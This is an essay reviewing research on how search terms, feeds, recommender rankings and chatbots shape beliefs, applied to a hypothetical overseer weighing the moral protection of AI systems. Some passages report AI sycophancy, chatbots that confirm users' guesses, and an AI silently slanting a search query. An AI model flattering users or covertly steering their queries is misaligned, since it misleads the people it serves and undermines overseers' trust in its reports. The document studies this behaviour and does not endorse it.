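Another study directly compared chosen and assigned search terms. It asked 751 people to rate the health effects of caffeine and write a search term. Half then searched with their own term, while the rest had to search for "caffeine health benefits and risks". People who had started one point apart on the rating scale were on average 0.64 points apart afterwards if they used their own terms, and 0.55 points apart if they used the assigned one.

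Balanced searching therefore slightly weakened the influence of people's earlier beliefs, which still accounted for most of what they believed after searching in both groups. If the same slopes applied to two overseers who began 40 percentage points apart, they would finish about 26 points apart after their own searches and 22 after the imposed one. Some of the narrowing in both groups may not be real, because people's ratings vary a little from one occasion to the next, but that affects both groups alike, so it can't explain the difference between them. Leung and Urminsky attributed only 0.045 of the 0.64 to the slant of people's own search terms.

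### A search engine that ignored the query

People who write their own query can still have little control over what they read, as one of Leung and Urminsky's studies shows. Participants named a food or drink they were unsure about, wrote a query about its health effects, and entered it into what they believed was a trial version of a new search engine. Whatever they entered, the engine showed them the top ten Google results for the name of the food or drink plus a phrase the researchers had picked at random, either "health benefits" or "health risks".

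The 674 people included in the analysis believed what they read. Those who saw results about benefits rated their food's healthiness 4.30 on average, compared with 3.62 for those who saw results about risks. The reported test statistic implies a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Both groups found the results about equally useful and relevant, so their satisfaction did not indicate that the results were one-sided.

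These participants chose the subject, wrote the question and judged the answers themselves, but two curators with opposite aims could still have moved their views in opposite directions. If an overseer asks an AI system for "research on whether language models feel distress" and it searches instead for "evidence that language models feel distress" without telling her, she may get ten accurate and relevant papers and have no reason to complain. To protect herself, she would need to see the query the system ran or put the same question to a system built by someone else.

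A search engine can also rewrite a query for good reasons. Leung and Urminsky found that an AI version of Microsoft's Bing sometimes changed "nuclear energy is good" to "nuclear energy pros and cons". It didn't do so consistently, and people who used it to search for the benefits of caffeine still came away with different beliefs from those who searched for the risks. An overseer who sees only the results can't easily tell whether the engine widened or narrowed her query.

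### Second searches, warnings and broader results

A small study of 130 people found no sign that searching again, which gives people a chance to broaden one-sided results, weakened the influence of their earlier beliefs. Half searched a second time. Their final beliefs had a correlation of 0.73 with their initial beliefs, compared with 0.58 among people who searched once, though that difference may be due to chance.

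A warning helped more. In a study of 431 people, the researchers told each person to search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine. Some first had to consider how their beliefs might differ if they used the opposite term. The two groups finished 1.67 points apart without this prompt and 0.87 points apart with it, so the prompt removed about half of the difference. An overseer could ask herself the same question before every search, but people who know that half of the material is missing still have to guess what it says.

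In three studies, the researchers also varied the results people saw. Some people saw answers based only on their own query, while others saw a broader mixture of results (in the search engine studies) or an answer covering several perspectives (in the chatbot study). Higher ratings mean a more favourable view of caffeine or of how thinking ability changes with age.

| Subject and tool | Participants | Belief after narrower results | Belief after broader results |
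|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine, search engine | 193 | 4.22 | 4.72 |
| Age and thinking, search engine | 770 | 3.28 | 3.88 |
| Age and thinking, chatbot | 793 | 3.40 | 3.98 |

People rated the broader answers no less useful or relevant than the narrower ones. Leung and Urminsky conclude that search engines and chatbots could give broader answers without disappointing users, and that this works better than relying on people to correct themselves.

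This is good evidence that broader results change beliefs, but weaker evidence that they improve them. In all three studies the average moved in the favourable direction, apparently because people's own queries brought back gloomy material. In a related study, people who saw results for their own terms ended up about as negative about caffeine as people who saw results for "caffeine health risks". A search engine that simply ranked good news higher would also have raised the average. The comparisons in the table don't show whether people who started with different views moved closer together, or whether anyone became more accurate. The study with the imposed search term did test whether views moved closer together, and found only a modest difference.

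The engine could also let the reader decide. In a survey of 101 people, 84 per cent said they would be interested in a "Search Broadly" button. They might not press it, though, because people don't always use the access they have.

### Free access that few people used

Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, recruited about 1,800 Chinese undergraduates at two universities in Beijing and set aside those who already used tools to get around the government's internet controls. They gave a random two thirds of the others 18 months of free access to blocked foreign websites, including those of many newspapers, and could see which foreign sites the students then visited.

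Free access alone had almost no effect on what students knew or believed about politics. Only 55 per cent of those given only access activated the tool, whereas 86 per cent of students who won a free account with a video service activated the account within a week. Fewer than 5 per cent of the tool's active users regularly visited foreign news sites. Fear doesn't seem to be the main reason. Many students used the tool for pornography though they knew the researchers were recording their visits, and small rewards were later enough to get students to read foreign news.

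Some students with access also received encouragement for four months. For the first two months they got newsletters that described foreign news sites and pointed out that these sites often covered sensitive events differently. The students barely responded. For the next two months they could take four short quizzes, each worth $2.50, with answers on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. Reading rose to nearly six minutes a week among students who had activated the tool.

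The reading continued after the payments stopped. For the remaining year or so, students who had received encouragement spent an average of 3.4 minutes a week more on the site than students with access alone. That is very little time, though even paying subscribers in the United States spent only about 13 minutes a week. In the week of the fiftieth anniversary of the Cultural Revolution, which Chinese media hardly mentioned, the encouraged students spent about nine minutes on the site and those with access alone spent about two, according to the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019). About 23 per cent of the encouraged students paid to keep their access when the free period ended.

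Chen and Yang think many students had underestimated how much they could learn from foreign news, and found this out only by reading some. They compare this to a player who underestimates an unfamiliar slot machine, never tries it, and so never learns that it pays well. They acknowledge that habit could also explain why the students kept reading, but the students did come to trust foreign outlets more and expect to learn more from them.

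The overseer could make the same mistake even if she had no wish to avoid opposing views. Suppose she expects one essay in twenty by defenders of AI protection to be worth her time, when the true figure is one in four. She skips them all and never finds out she was wrong. If she had been too optimistic instead, she would have read a few, found them poor and corrected herself. So when she chooses her own reading, an unduly low opinion of a source can last much longer than an unduly high one. A short period of assigned reading at the start could correct this, and she could choose for herself afterwards. The newsletters suggest that telling her about good opposing essays wouldn't be enough.

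Someone would still have to choose the sample, and in Beijing that choice mattered a lot. By the end, students who had received both access and encouragement rated their trust in the central government about 1.6 points lower on a 0-to-10 scale than students who had not been reading foreign news. They were also 13.5 percentage points more likely to plan to attend graduate school abroad.

Out of seven questions about recent events that Chinese media had not covered, the students who read the foreign newspaper answered almost one more correctly. They did no worse on events that Chinese media had covered, so the foreign news seems to have added to their knowledge without displacing much. But they apparently also absorbed some of the newspaper's outlook, and their forecasts became too gloomy about China. They expected the Shanghai stock index to end 2017 at about 3,046, while other students guessed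 roughly 3,364. It ended at 3,307. They also became more optimistic about American economic growth, which moved their forecasts further from the true rate.

The students came from two selective universities, and people with less time or less education might respond differently to the same offer. About a quarter of the students had dropped out of the study by the final survey, though at similar rates in each group.

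### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

The Beijing experiment inspired a similar one in the United States. In *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) used television records to find regular viewers of the conservative channel Fox News, then paid some of them to watch its more liberal rival CNN.

Lempinen (2022), in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*, reports that the researchers found 763 people who had been watching about 14 hours of Fox News and were willing to switch for at least an hour a week. They picked about 40 per cent at random and offered them $15 an hour to watch CNN on weekday evenings in September 2020, two months before a presidential election. These viewers watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week. The researchers quizzed them on the programmes to check that they were watching. Broockman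 and Kalla told Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, that viewers answered an average of 12.4 of 15 questions correctly.

CNN had been concentrating on the coronavirus pandemic and Fox News on racial protests. Viewers who switched became more supportive of voting by post and less likely to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent ballots. Their ratings of Donald Trump, then president, fell by about three points on a scale of how warmly people feel towards someone. Their votes did not change, and their attitudes on policing, climate change and race mostly stayed the same.

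CNN's coverage wasn't balanced either. Broockman and Kalla note that it gave less attention to one of the president's diplomatic successes, a set of agreements between Israel and two Arab states. Viewers who switched learned more of what favoured one side and less of what favoured the other. The experiment shows that a change of source can move committed viewers, but not how far they would have moved if they had watched both channels equally.

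The viewers did become less likely to agree that Fox News would discuss it if Trump did something bad. Readers of slanted sources need to know about such omissions, since in the formal models a friendly adviser is useful only to a reader who remembers that he is friendly. An overseer who spends a month reading the other side's journals may likewise learn which facts her usual sources leave out, and could allow for that when she returns to them.

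Two months after the payments ended, most of the viewers had returned to Fox News and to their earlier opinions. By contrast, the students in Beijing kept reading foreign newspapers for more than a year. One possible reason is that the students came to value those newspapers, whereas the Fox News viewers trusted their own channel less but thought no better of CNN. The viewers also had a low opinion of CNN from the start, while many students had never tried a foreign newspaper. If so, assigned reading has a lasting effect on later choices mainly when readers find a source better than they expected. This is a reason for the overseer to begin with the best opponents, even if they are not the most typical.

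The experiment may also make switching look easier than it is. Everyone in it had already agreed to watch CNN for money, so it provides no evidence about viewers who would have refused.

### Choosing or receiving at random

De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues compared people who could choose what to read with people who were assigned an article, which neither field experiment did. They first asked 7,298 Americans whether they would most like to read an article from Fox News, the liberal channel MSNBC, or the Food Network, which covers cooking. After some unrelated tasks, they let a randomly selected half of the participants choose an article and assigned one at random to each of the rest. The Fox News article opposed legalising marijuana, and the MSNBC article supported it in otherwise nearly identical words. Participants then answered ten questions about drugs, and the researchers combined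 the answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

Choices partly followed party loyalties. Among Republicans, 61 per cent chose Fox News and 12 per cent chose MSNBC. Democrats were less one-sided, with 45 per cent choosing MSNBC and 24 per cent choosing Fox News. After reading, those who had preferred and chosen Fox News scored 0.16 higher than those who had preferred and chosen MSNBC.

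Comparing the people who received an article at random shows how much of that gap the reading caused. Among those who preferred Fox News, people who read its article scored 0.035 higher than people who read MSNBC's. Among those who preferred MSNBC, the difference was 0.018, too small to distinguish from zero. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues estimate that the gap would have shrunk from 0.16 to about 0.10 if each group had read the other's article.

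However, giving each side its opponent's article is a stronger treatment than removing choice. The same figures imply that if both groups had read the same article, the gap would have been about 0.125 with an article from MSNBC and 0.14 with one from Fox News. On this estimate, between 11 and 22 per cent of the gap arose because the groups had read different articles, and the rest was there before they started. This agrees well with the caffeine study, in which an imposed search only slightly weakened the influence of earlier beliefs.

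The experiment also bears on whether choosing makes people more stubborn. People who chose an article ended up with about the same opinions as people who happened to receive one from the source they preferred. What they read seems to have mattered more than who picked it. If the same holds for the overseer, a designer gains nothing by assigning her the list she would have chosen anyway.

These estimates are fragile because they assume that people who pick a different source from the one they named respond like everyone else. Between 16 and 19 per cent of the people who could choose did this, a few minutes after naming a source. If opinions differed by even about 0.02 between those who named a source and those who would actually have picked it, the researchers could no longer be sure of the direction of the main effects.

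In *Media Measurement Matters*, Wittenberg, Baum and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 3,513 people, nearly all of whom let the researchers observe their web browsing. When the researchers grouped participants by the sources they said they preferred, the other side's articles again appeared to influence them somewhat. When the researchers grouped participants by the news they had actually been reading, those with the most one-sided habits hardly changed their views, and any change came mainly from articles on their own side. Under both groupings, either channel could persuade people who preferred entertainment to news.

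Assigned opposing material may therefore have the least effect on the people who most need it. An overseer who has spent years reading only engineers who regard AI systems as tools may be much harder to persuade than one who has never followed the debate. This is a reason to give overseers a mixed reading list before their reading habits form.

All of these choice experiments used a single short article, while a reflection procedure might involve hundreds. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) tested how long the effects last. In three experiments, on marijuana and on breaking up large technology companies, a short article or video could still influence opinions about a week later. They also cite earlier work in which such effects fell by about half within ten days and then held steady for up to a month. But they concluded that they couldn't realistically test whether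 repeated exposure adds up, because the experiment would need too many people. We therefore can't predict the effect of a long course of one-sided reading by multiplying the effect of one article.

### Whether people reject the other side's evidence

Assigning opposing arguments would be pointless if the overseer dismissed everything she hadn't chosen, and harmful if it strengthened her original view. The best-known evidence of harm is the death penalty experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which the two sides reported moving further apart after reading the same studies. But the experimenters asked participants how their views had shifted since the start instead of comparing ratings from before and after. Someone who has just spent half an hour finding faults in an unwelcome study may feel more certain even if her position hasn't changed.

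The bias in judgement is well supported. Ditto and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, pooled 51 experiments and found that people judged information more favourably when it suited their politics than when otherwise identical information challenged them. Liberals and conservatives did so to about the same degree. The average effect was moderate, with a correlation of about 0.25.

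Yet people can think poorly of an argument and still shift their views towards it. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), the political scientist Alexander Coppock argues from a large collection of survey experiments that persuasive information moves people on opposite sides in the same direction, towards the evidence, and by similar amounts, so they still disagree afterwards.

The running example shows how both findings could be true of the same reader. Suppose the overseer discounts unwelcome arguments, so that each argument for protection multiplies her odds by only 1.2, while each argument against still divides them by 1.5. If she reads one argument for protection, her estimate rises from 30 per cent to 34, which is in the right direction but less than the argument warrants. If she also reads an equally strong argument against, her estimate falls to about 26 per cent. A biased reader can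 therefore learn from an opposing argument read alone, but become more entrenched after reading one argument from each side.

It is less clear whether real readers discount arguments this heavily. Most of the experiments with assigned material fit Coppock's account. The Fox News article on marijuana moved opinion in a conservative direction in all three groups, though not reliably among people who preferred MSNBC. Committed Fox News viewers accepted some of what they heard on CNN. In Beijing, the effects were larger among students who started with more favourable views of the Chinese government, although students who were already critical had less room to move. People with one-sided browsing habits are the main exception, and even they showed little sign of shifting against the assigned material.

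Researchers had good reasons to expect opinions to shift on the subjects they chose. Leung and Urminsky picked caffeine partly because people's views on it can change, and they warn that broader search results may change beliefs less where people hold strong political opinions. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues chose marijuana because the parties were not far apart on it, though they found similar patterns on three other issues. Opinion on the moral protection of AI systems might resemble opinion on marijuana now, while few people have settled views, and come to resemble opinion on abortion if political parties take sides.

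Parallel movement also means that shared reading may not produce agreement. Suppose two overseers start at 30 and 70 per cent, read the same argument for protection, and give it full weight. They move to 39 and 78 per cent. Neither has rejected the argument, but they remain about 39 points apart.

### What people learn by choosing

Experiments on learning provide the best evidence that self-directed inquiry, despite its risks, can help people reach the right answer. In *Is It Better to Select or to Receive?* (2014), the psychologists Doug Markant and Todd Gureckis had people learn to sort simple objects into two categories. Some participants designed the examples they wanted to see and then learned which category each belonged to. Others watched the same sequence of examples without choosing any. Because the information was identical, any difference between the groups had to come from the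 choosing.

When a simple rule separated the categories, people who chose examples learned better than people who watched. Markant and Gureckis attribute this to the guesses learners have in mind. Someone who suspects the boundary lies at a certain size will ask about an object of almost exactly that size, and the answer will settle the matter. A person watching may have a different guess and so learn little from the same example. The advantage was less clear when the rule combined two features.

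An overseer's questions can be just as specific. One overseer might suspect that AI systems report distress only because they learned to imitate human writing, and would want to read about systems whose training material contained few descriptions of distress. Another might suspect that the reports depend on how people phrase their questions, and would want experiments that vary the phrasing. If they had to swap reading lists, both would read relevant research but still have their main doubt unanswered. A standard list of five arguments from each side might not address either doubt.

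Choosing helps most when each answer shapes the next question, as it normally would in a long inquiry. Participants in the marijuana experiment read one opinion article, with no puzzle to solve and no chance to follow up. This may explain why those who chose an article ended up much like those who received their preferred source.

The learning experiments also had the advantage that participants learned an object's true category every time they asked about one, so even a biased query brought back a correct answer. But if the overseer looks for a flaw in an argument for protection, no one can tell her with the same authority whether she has found one, and a biased web search may return ten articles by people who share her bias. The benefits of choosing one's own questions should therefore carry over best to the factual parts of her inquiry.

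People can choose a question without choosing which side answers it. In Leung and Urminsky's chatbot study, both groups wrote their own queries, but one group received answers that covered several perspectives. An overseer could likewise write her own questions and ask for the strongest replies from each side, along with a record of the exact query the system ran and the sources it left out.

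## Search and feed data: how much narrowing comes from users and how much from ranking

An overseer who recorded everything a system offered her and everything she opened could start to see whether her one-sided reading came from her own choices or the system's. Researchers have collected such records for search engines and social media, mostly for political news in the United States.

### Measuring what people see and what they open

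Exposure is what a service puts on someone's screen, and engagement is what the person does with it, such as opening a link. If a search engine shows the overseer five articles for protection and five against, and she opens one for and four against, her exposure was balanced but her engagement wasn't. If it shows her one article for protection and nine against, she will probably read mostly articles against it, whatever her preference.

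Researchers can't read millions of web pages to judge each one's political slant, so they usually score the source. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, used scores based on who shared a news site on Twitter. Scores range from −1 for a site that only Democrats shared to 1 for a site that only Republicans shared. The *Washington Post* scores −0.23 and Fox News 0.61. A score of zero means that both parties shared the site equally, not that it is neutral or accurate. Every article on a site gets the same score.

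### What Google showed and what people chose

Around the US elections of 2018 and 2020, Robertson and colleagues asked survey participants to install a browser extension that saved the Google results on their screens. The researchers used browsing records to see which results people followed and which other sites they visited. According to Northeastern University, the final analysis covered search results for 275 people in 2018 and 418 in 2020.

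The table, from an earlier version with slightly different samples, gives the difference in average news score between strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

| News sites | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Shown in Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Followed from Google results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Visited in all browsing | 0.206 | 0.134 |

Google showed the two groups similar sources, but they differed more in which ones they followed. In 2018, the gap in what they followed was 1.7 times the gap in what they saw, and in 2020 it was 2.6 times. The largest gap in the table is about a quarter of the distance between Fox News and the *Washington Post*, so the average strong partisan was far from reading only one side's news. Some readers were extreme, however, and about 12 per cent of participants accounted for 90 per cent of visits to news sites that reviewers had rated unreliable.

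In 2020, strong Republicans and independents saw slightly different sources, partly because they typed different queries. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for search terms. This fits the search-term experiments, in which some people chose terms that leaned towards what they already believed.

Readers' own choices don't account for all of the remaining gap, because some of their visits to news sites began with links in social media feeds, which other systems ranked. A comparison between two groups also can't detect a ranking that pushes everyone the same way, such as one that shows every overseer eight arguments for protection and two against. Robertson and colleagues have good evidence that Google was not giving each side its own version of the news, but that doesn't rule out Google steering both sides in the same direction.

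Search can broaden what people read. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) placed participants on a political scale from 0 to 10 and measured the variance in position among each news site's visitors. The average variance was 3.59 for visits through Google and 2.92 for other visits. It also concludes that a site's rank matters more than its familiarity when people select news. An overseer with narrow habits may therefore open unfamiliar sources because they appear near the top. This helps her if the ranking is good but leaves her open to steering if it isn't.

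### Automated viewers on YouTube and TikTok

YouTube's recommendations depend on what a person has watched, and they also influence what the person watches next. To separate the two effects, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used automated accounts that copied 125 real viewing histories, selected from the browsing records of 87,988 Americans. They deliberately took 93 of the 125 from people who watched far-right videos, although such histories made up only about 1 per cent of the full set.

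For each real person's watch history, four accounts watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the person had watched. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations. One took the top video in the sidebar, another took a random video from the sidebar, and the third took a random video from the home page.

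The accounts that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan viewing than the real people. The difference was small for people who watched mainstream news and large for heavy viewers of far-right videos. For every 30 extra far-right videos among the first 60, the difference grew by 0.06 to 0.09 points, or about one standard deviation on the partisanship scale for videos.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues also took accounts with a far-right viewing history and switched them to videos that someone with moderate tastes would watch. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 of these videos, but a few still appeared on the home page after 90. A longer far-right history slowed the change on the home page but not in the sidebar. If an overseer decides to read more widely, her recommendations may therefore take time to change.

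Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's own preferences mostly determine what they watch. But the real viewing histories included videos that YouTube had recommended, so the experiment compares a person using YouTube with YouTube's recommendations alone. A recommender can also be more moderate than a far-right viewer and still favour that viewer's side. If 60 per cent of an assistant's suggestions support "no" and the overseer would have picked 70 per cent on her own, following the suggestions would make her reading less one-sided, but it would still favour "no". The results apply only to the period after YouTube changed its system in 2019 to recommend less borderline content.

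Other audits of YouTube were less reassuring. In one, researchers used 100,000 automated accounts and argued that the site directed right-wing users towards extreme material.

TikTok gives its users less control, because its main feed is almost entirely recommendations. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, ran 323 week-long tests with automated accounts, most of which first watched up to 400 videos favouring one party. Accounts trained on Republican videos then received about 11.5 per cent more material favouring their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos did. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5 per cent more material from the opposing side than the Republican ones did, much of it attacks on Democrats.

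Likes, comments and viewing figures did not explain this imbalance. Differences in viewers' tastes cannot explain it either, because the accounts were programs following the same routine. The cause may be TikTok's ranking or the supply of videos. The researchers could classify only videos with transcripts, about a quarter of the recommendations, and they could not measure attitudes because the accounts had no human viewers. Still, the result suggests that two overseers with opposite but equally one-sided reading habits could receive reading lists that favor their own side to different degrees.

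### Changing the mixture

If one-sided feeds make people's views more extreme, a more mixed feed should moderate them. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 23,377 Facebook users for three months around the 2020 election. For a random half of them, Facebook lowered the ranking of all posts from friends, groups and pages that shared the user's politics.

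The share of posts from like-minded sources fell from 54 to 36 per cent. The share from opposing sources rose only from 21 to 28 per cent, and sources with no clear leaning made up the rest of the difference. Users partly offset the change by becoming more likely to click on, like or comment on each like-minded post they still saw, and less likely to respond to each opposing one.

The researchers found no measurable change on eight measures of attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, extremity of views and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. One likely reason is that only about 7 per cent of what a typical user saw on Facebook was political, and people also got information elsewhere. The experiment could not measure the effects of years of earlier use and, for ethical reasons, didn't test whether adding like-minded posts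 would make people more extreme.

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that resembled YouTube and recruited 8,883 people for four experiments, each on either gun control or the minimum wage. In three of them, people watched a first video and then chose up to four more, each from a list of four recommendations. Some people were always offered two videos from each side, while others were offered three that agreed with the video they had just watched and one that didn't.

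In these experiments, people with liberal or conservative views on the subject chose videos from their own side 4 to 5 percentage points more often than they would have by picking at random. Replacing balanced recommendations with slanted ones raised the share of videos from their own side by 6 points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. On this site, the mix of recommendations therefore influenced viewing at least as much as viewers' preference for agreement did.

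Most effects on opinions were indistinguishable from zero, and the exceptions were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed series of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme, and which series they watched made no detectable difference to their views. But sessions averaged only 23 minutes, and the experiments did not test the effect of months of viewing.

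### When ranking learns from choices

Many critics of social media fear a loop in which people click on what they agree with and the ranking system then shows them more of it. In such a loop, even a mild preference for agreement could have a large effect. Suppose an assistant offers the overseer equal numbers of arguments from each side, and she is one and a half times as likely to open an argument that agrees with her as one that disagrees. Sixty per cent of the arguments she opens will agree with her. If the assistant then gives each new list the same mix as the arguments she last opened, the share that agree will rise to 69 per cent of those she opens from the second list and 88 per cent of those she opens from the fifth. By then, 84 per cent of the arguments on the list itself will agree with her.

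A researcher who saw only the fifth list would blame the assistant for almost all of the imbalance, although it had only copied her choices. But if the assistant had kept offering balanced lists, she would have stayed at 60 per cent. Her taste and the copying were both necessary for the result, so there is no single correct way to divide responsibility between them.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that ranking can also change what people choose for themselves. In 2023, X let its users choose between an algorithmic feed, which included posts from strangers, and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The researchers paid 4,965 American users to use one of the two, assigned at random, for about seven weeks.

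People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became about 0.12 standard deviations more conservative in their views on policy and current events. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not change their views. Neither switch had a detectable effect on party loyalty or on hostility between the parties.

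The accounts that people followed may explain the difference. The ranked feed contained more posts by conservative activists, and people who switched to it began following more of these activists. As a result, the share of posts by conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher even in their chronological feeds. Someone who turns the ranking off still sees posts from accounts they found through it, and a log would record those posts as the user's own choice.

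The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. The researchers had data on followed accounts for 2,387 participants, fewer than half of those in the study. Only a quarter of participants had started on the chronological feed. They had to select it themselves, so they may respond differently from people who accept the default. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but not for everything that might lead someone to prefer a chronological feed.

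It nevertheless suggests caution about earlier results. In 2020, researchers replaced the ranked feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones and found no effect on political attitudes. Those users may have kept following accounts that the ranking had introduced to them. Similarly, if a designer switches off an overseer's reading assistant after a year and the overseer's views don't change, the designer can't conclude that the assistant had no influence. Giving the assistant to some new overseers and not to others would be more informative.

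A separate experiment suggests that the accounts people follow can affect their opinions. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 during the 2024 election campaign and used quizzes with rewards to get some of them to follow assigned video creators. Following progressive-minded creators shifted their policy views to the left. Because the creators were assigned, the experiment doesn't show who would have found them unprompted.

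### Changing the tone

Other experiments ranked posts by tone rather than by which side they came from. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a language model to find posts on X that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. For a week, they moved such posts down some participants' feeds and added more to others' feeds. 1,256 people completed the study.

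People who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt about 2.5 degrees colder. The experiment measured only feelings and emotions, so we don't know whether anyone changed their mind about an issue. About three quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X. An overseer may also fail to notice that a curator has changed the tone of what she reads.

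In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test with 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit. It began before the 2024 election and lasted six months. They tried five new rankings, one of which added news from a politically varied set of outlets. Together, the new rankings reduced hostility between the parties by about 0.03 standard deviations, and users reported slightly worse experiences. The browser extension worked only on desktop computers, though people do most of their social media reading on phones.

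None of the five rankings improved people's knowledge of the news, including the one that added news. Making an overseer feel warmer towards people who disagree with her may help her listen to them, but these results provide no evidence that it would make her better informed.

### How the laboratory compares

People prefer material from their own side in both laboratory work and platform data, but the strength of the preference differs. In the experiments that Hart and colleagues pooled, the average preference was equivalent to choosing agreeing items about 60 per cent of the time. On the site that resembled YouTube, the figure was about 55 per cent when recommendations were balanced. An overseer with that weaker preference would pick about 5.5 agreeing arguments out of ten, and her estimate would fall from 30 per cent to about 22 per cent, compared with 16 per cent at the laboratory average.

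One reason may be that viewers couldn't always tell which side a video was on. Liu and colleagues asked people to guess this from the picture and title, and people did better than chance but made many mistakes. A designer could hide each article's conclusion until the overseer has chosen to read it. That would make it harder for her to choose articles she already agrees with, though it might also make it harder to find an answer to a specific doubt.

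Facebook feeds were more one-sided than the laboratory average. In the group whose feeds Nyhan and colleagues did not alter, about 72 per cent of posts from sources with a clear leaning came from the user's own side. That is close to the overseer's seven-to-three selection, but users did not pick those posts from a balanced list. Many came from friends, who tend to share the user's politics. Freedman and Sears described this "de facto" selective exposure in 1965. It can occur even if users don't prefer posts they agree with and the ranking doesn't favour such posts.

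The marijuana experiment makes the small effects on opinion less surprising, because most of the gap between the two sides existed before anyone read an article. Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN had clearer effects than changing the mix of posts on Facebook, perhaps because it replaced hours of political television rather than a few political posts among family news.

### From news feeds to moral reflection

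A click shows that someone opened a page, but not whether they read, understood or believed it. An overseer who opens five papers on AI distress to look for flaws leaves the same log as one who opens them to learn. Scoring a paper by its source can also misclassify it, because a journal that usually treats AI systems as tools might publish the best argument for protecting them.

One-sided reading could also matter more in a reflection procedure than in a news feed. The overseer would spend weeks or years on one question, while a Facebook user sees a little politics among much else. She might not have settled views about AI systems when she began, and one-sided reading early on could influence which authors she followed later. But she would know that her task was to reach a considered verdict, which people scrolling through a feed are not trying to do.

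The procedure could produce better evidence than these platforms do. With the overseer's consent, the system could record every list it offered and her estimates before and after reading. It could also sometimes replace its usual list with a random draw from a shared pool of arguments. She could then compare her choices from the usual and random lists to see how far the ranking had narrowed her reading and how far she had narrowed it herself. She would still need someone to check that the shared pool was balanced.

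## Experiments in which an AI answers the reader's questions

A search engine ranks pages that other people wrote, while an AI adviser writes a new answer to each question. The overseer still decides what to ask, but the adviser acts as a curator by choosing which facts to mention and how to word them. The way she phrases her questions influences those choices. In Leung and Urminsky's chatbot studies, for example, one-sided questions produced answers that shifted people's views in the same direction. An adviser can therefore steer the overseer, help her reinforce her existing views, or do both in one conversation.

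Sharma, Liao and Xiao recognized early, in *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), that chatbots might entrench people's opinions. They found that people asked a chatbot more one-sided questions than they asked an ordinary search engine, and even more when the chatbot voiced their own opinion.

Much of the later research concerns sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. One likely cause is that developers train chatbots on people's ratings, and people rate agreeable answers highly. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cite 2025 tests in which models agreed with a false belief about 64 per cent of the time when a user merely stated it. They then ran an experiment to learn how this agreement affects someone looking for the truth.

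### Looking for a rule with a chatbot's help

Batista and Griffiths adapted Wason's 2-4-6 task for 557 people. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it, and rated how likely they were to be right. A chatbot running GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence that fitted the rule, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Unlike Wason's participants, who proposed their own sequences, these participants only stated a guess, and the chatbot chose what evidence to show them.

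The researchers gave the chatbot different instructions for different participants.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A fifth version praised participants' thinking but had no instructions about sequences, and 11.8 per cent of its users found the rule.

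The ordinary chatbot had about the same effect as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Both left people slightly more confident and rarely right. The chatbot did the one-sided searching for them. If someone guessed "increases by two", a confirming chatbot might offer 8-10-12, which fits both that guess and the real rule.

Random sequences helped most. A sequence chosen to refute "increases by two", such as 2-8-14, still suggests that the numbers must increase, while a random one may contradict several assumptions at once. But random sequences also discouraged people. Most people who saw them never found the rule, and 16 per cent left without giving a final rating, compared with 2 per cent of those whose chatbot confirmed their guesses. An overseer who can change advisers at will might drop the one that helps her most.

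The puzzle took about five minutes and nothing depended on it, so the percentages may not apply to serious questions. Batista and Griffiths also give a mathematical reason to expect the same pattern elsewhere. Suppose a rational reader states a hypothesis, the chatbot replies with the kind of example she would expect to see if it were true, and she treats the example as independent evidence. On average, such readers get no closer to the truth.

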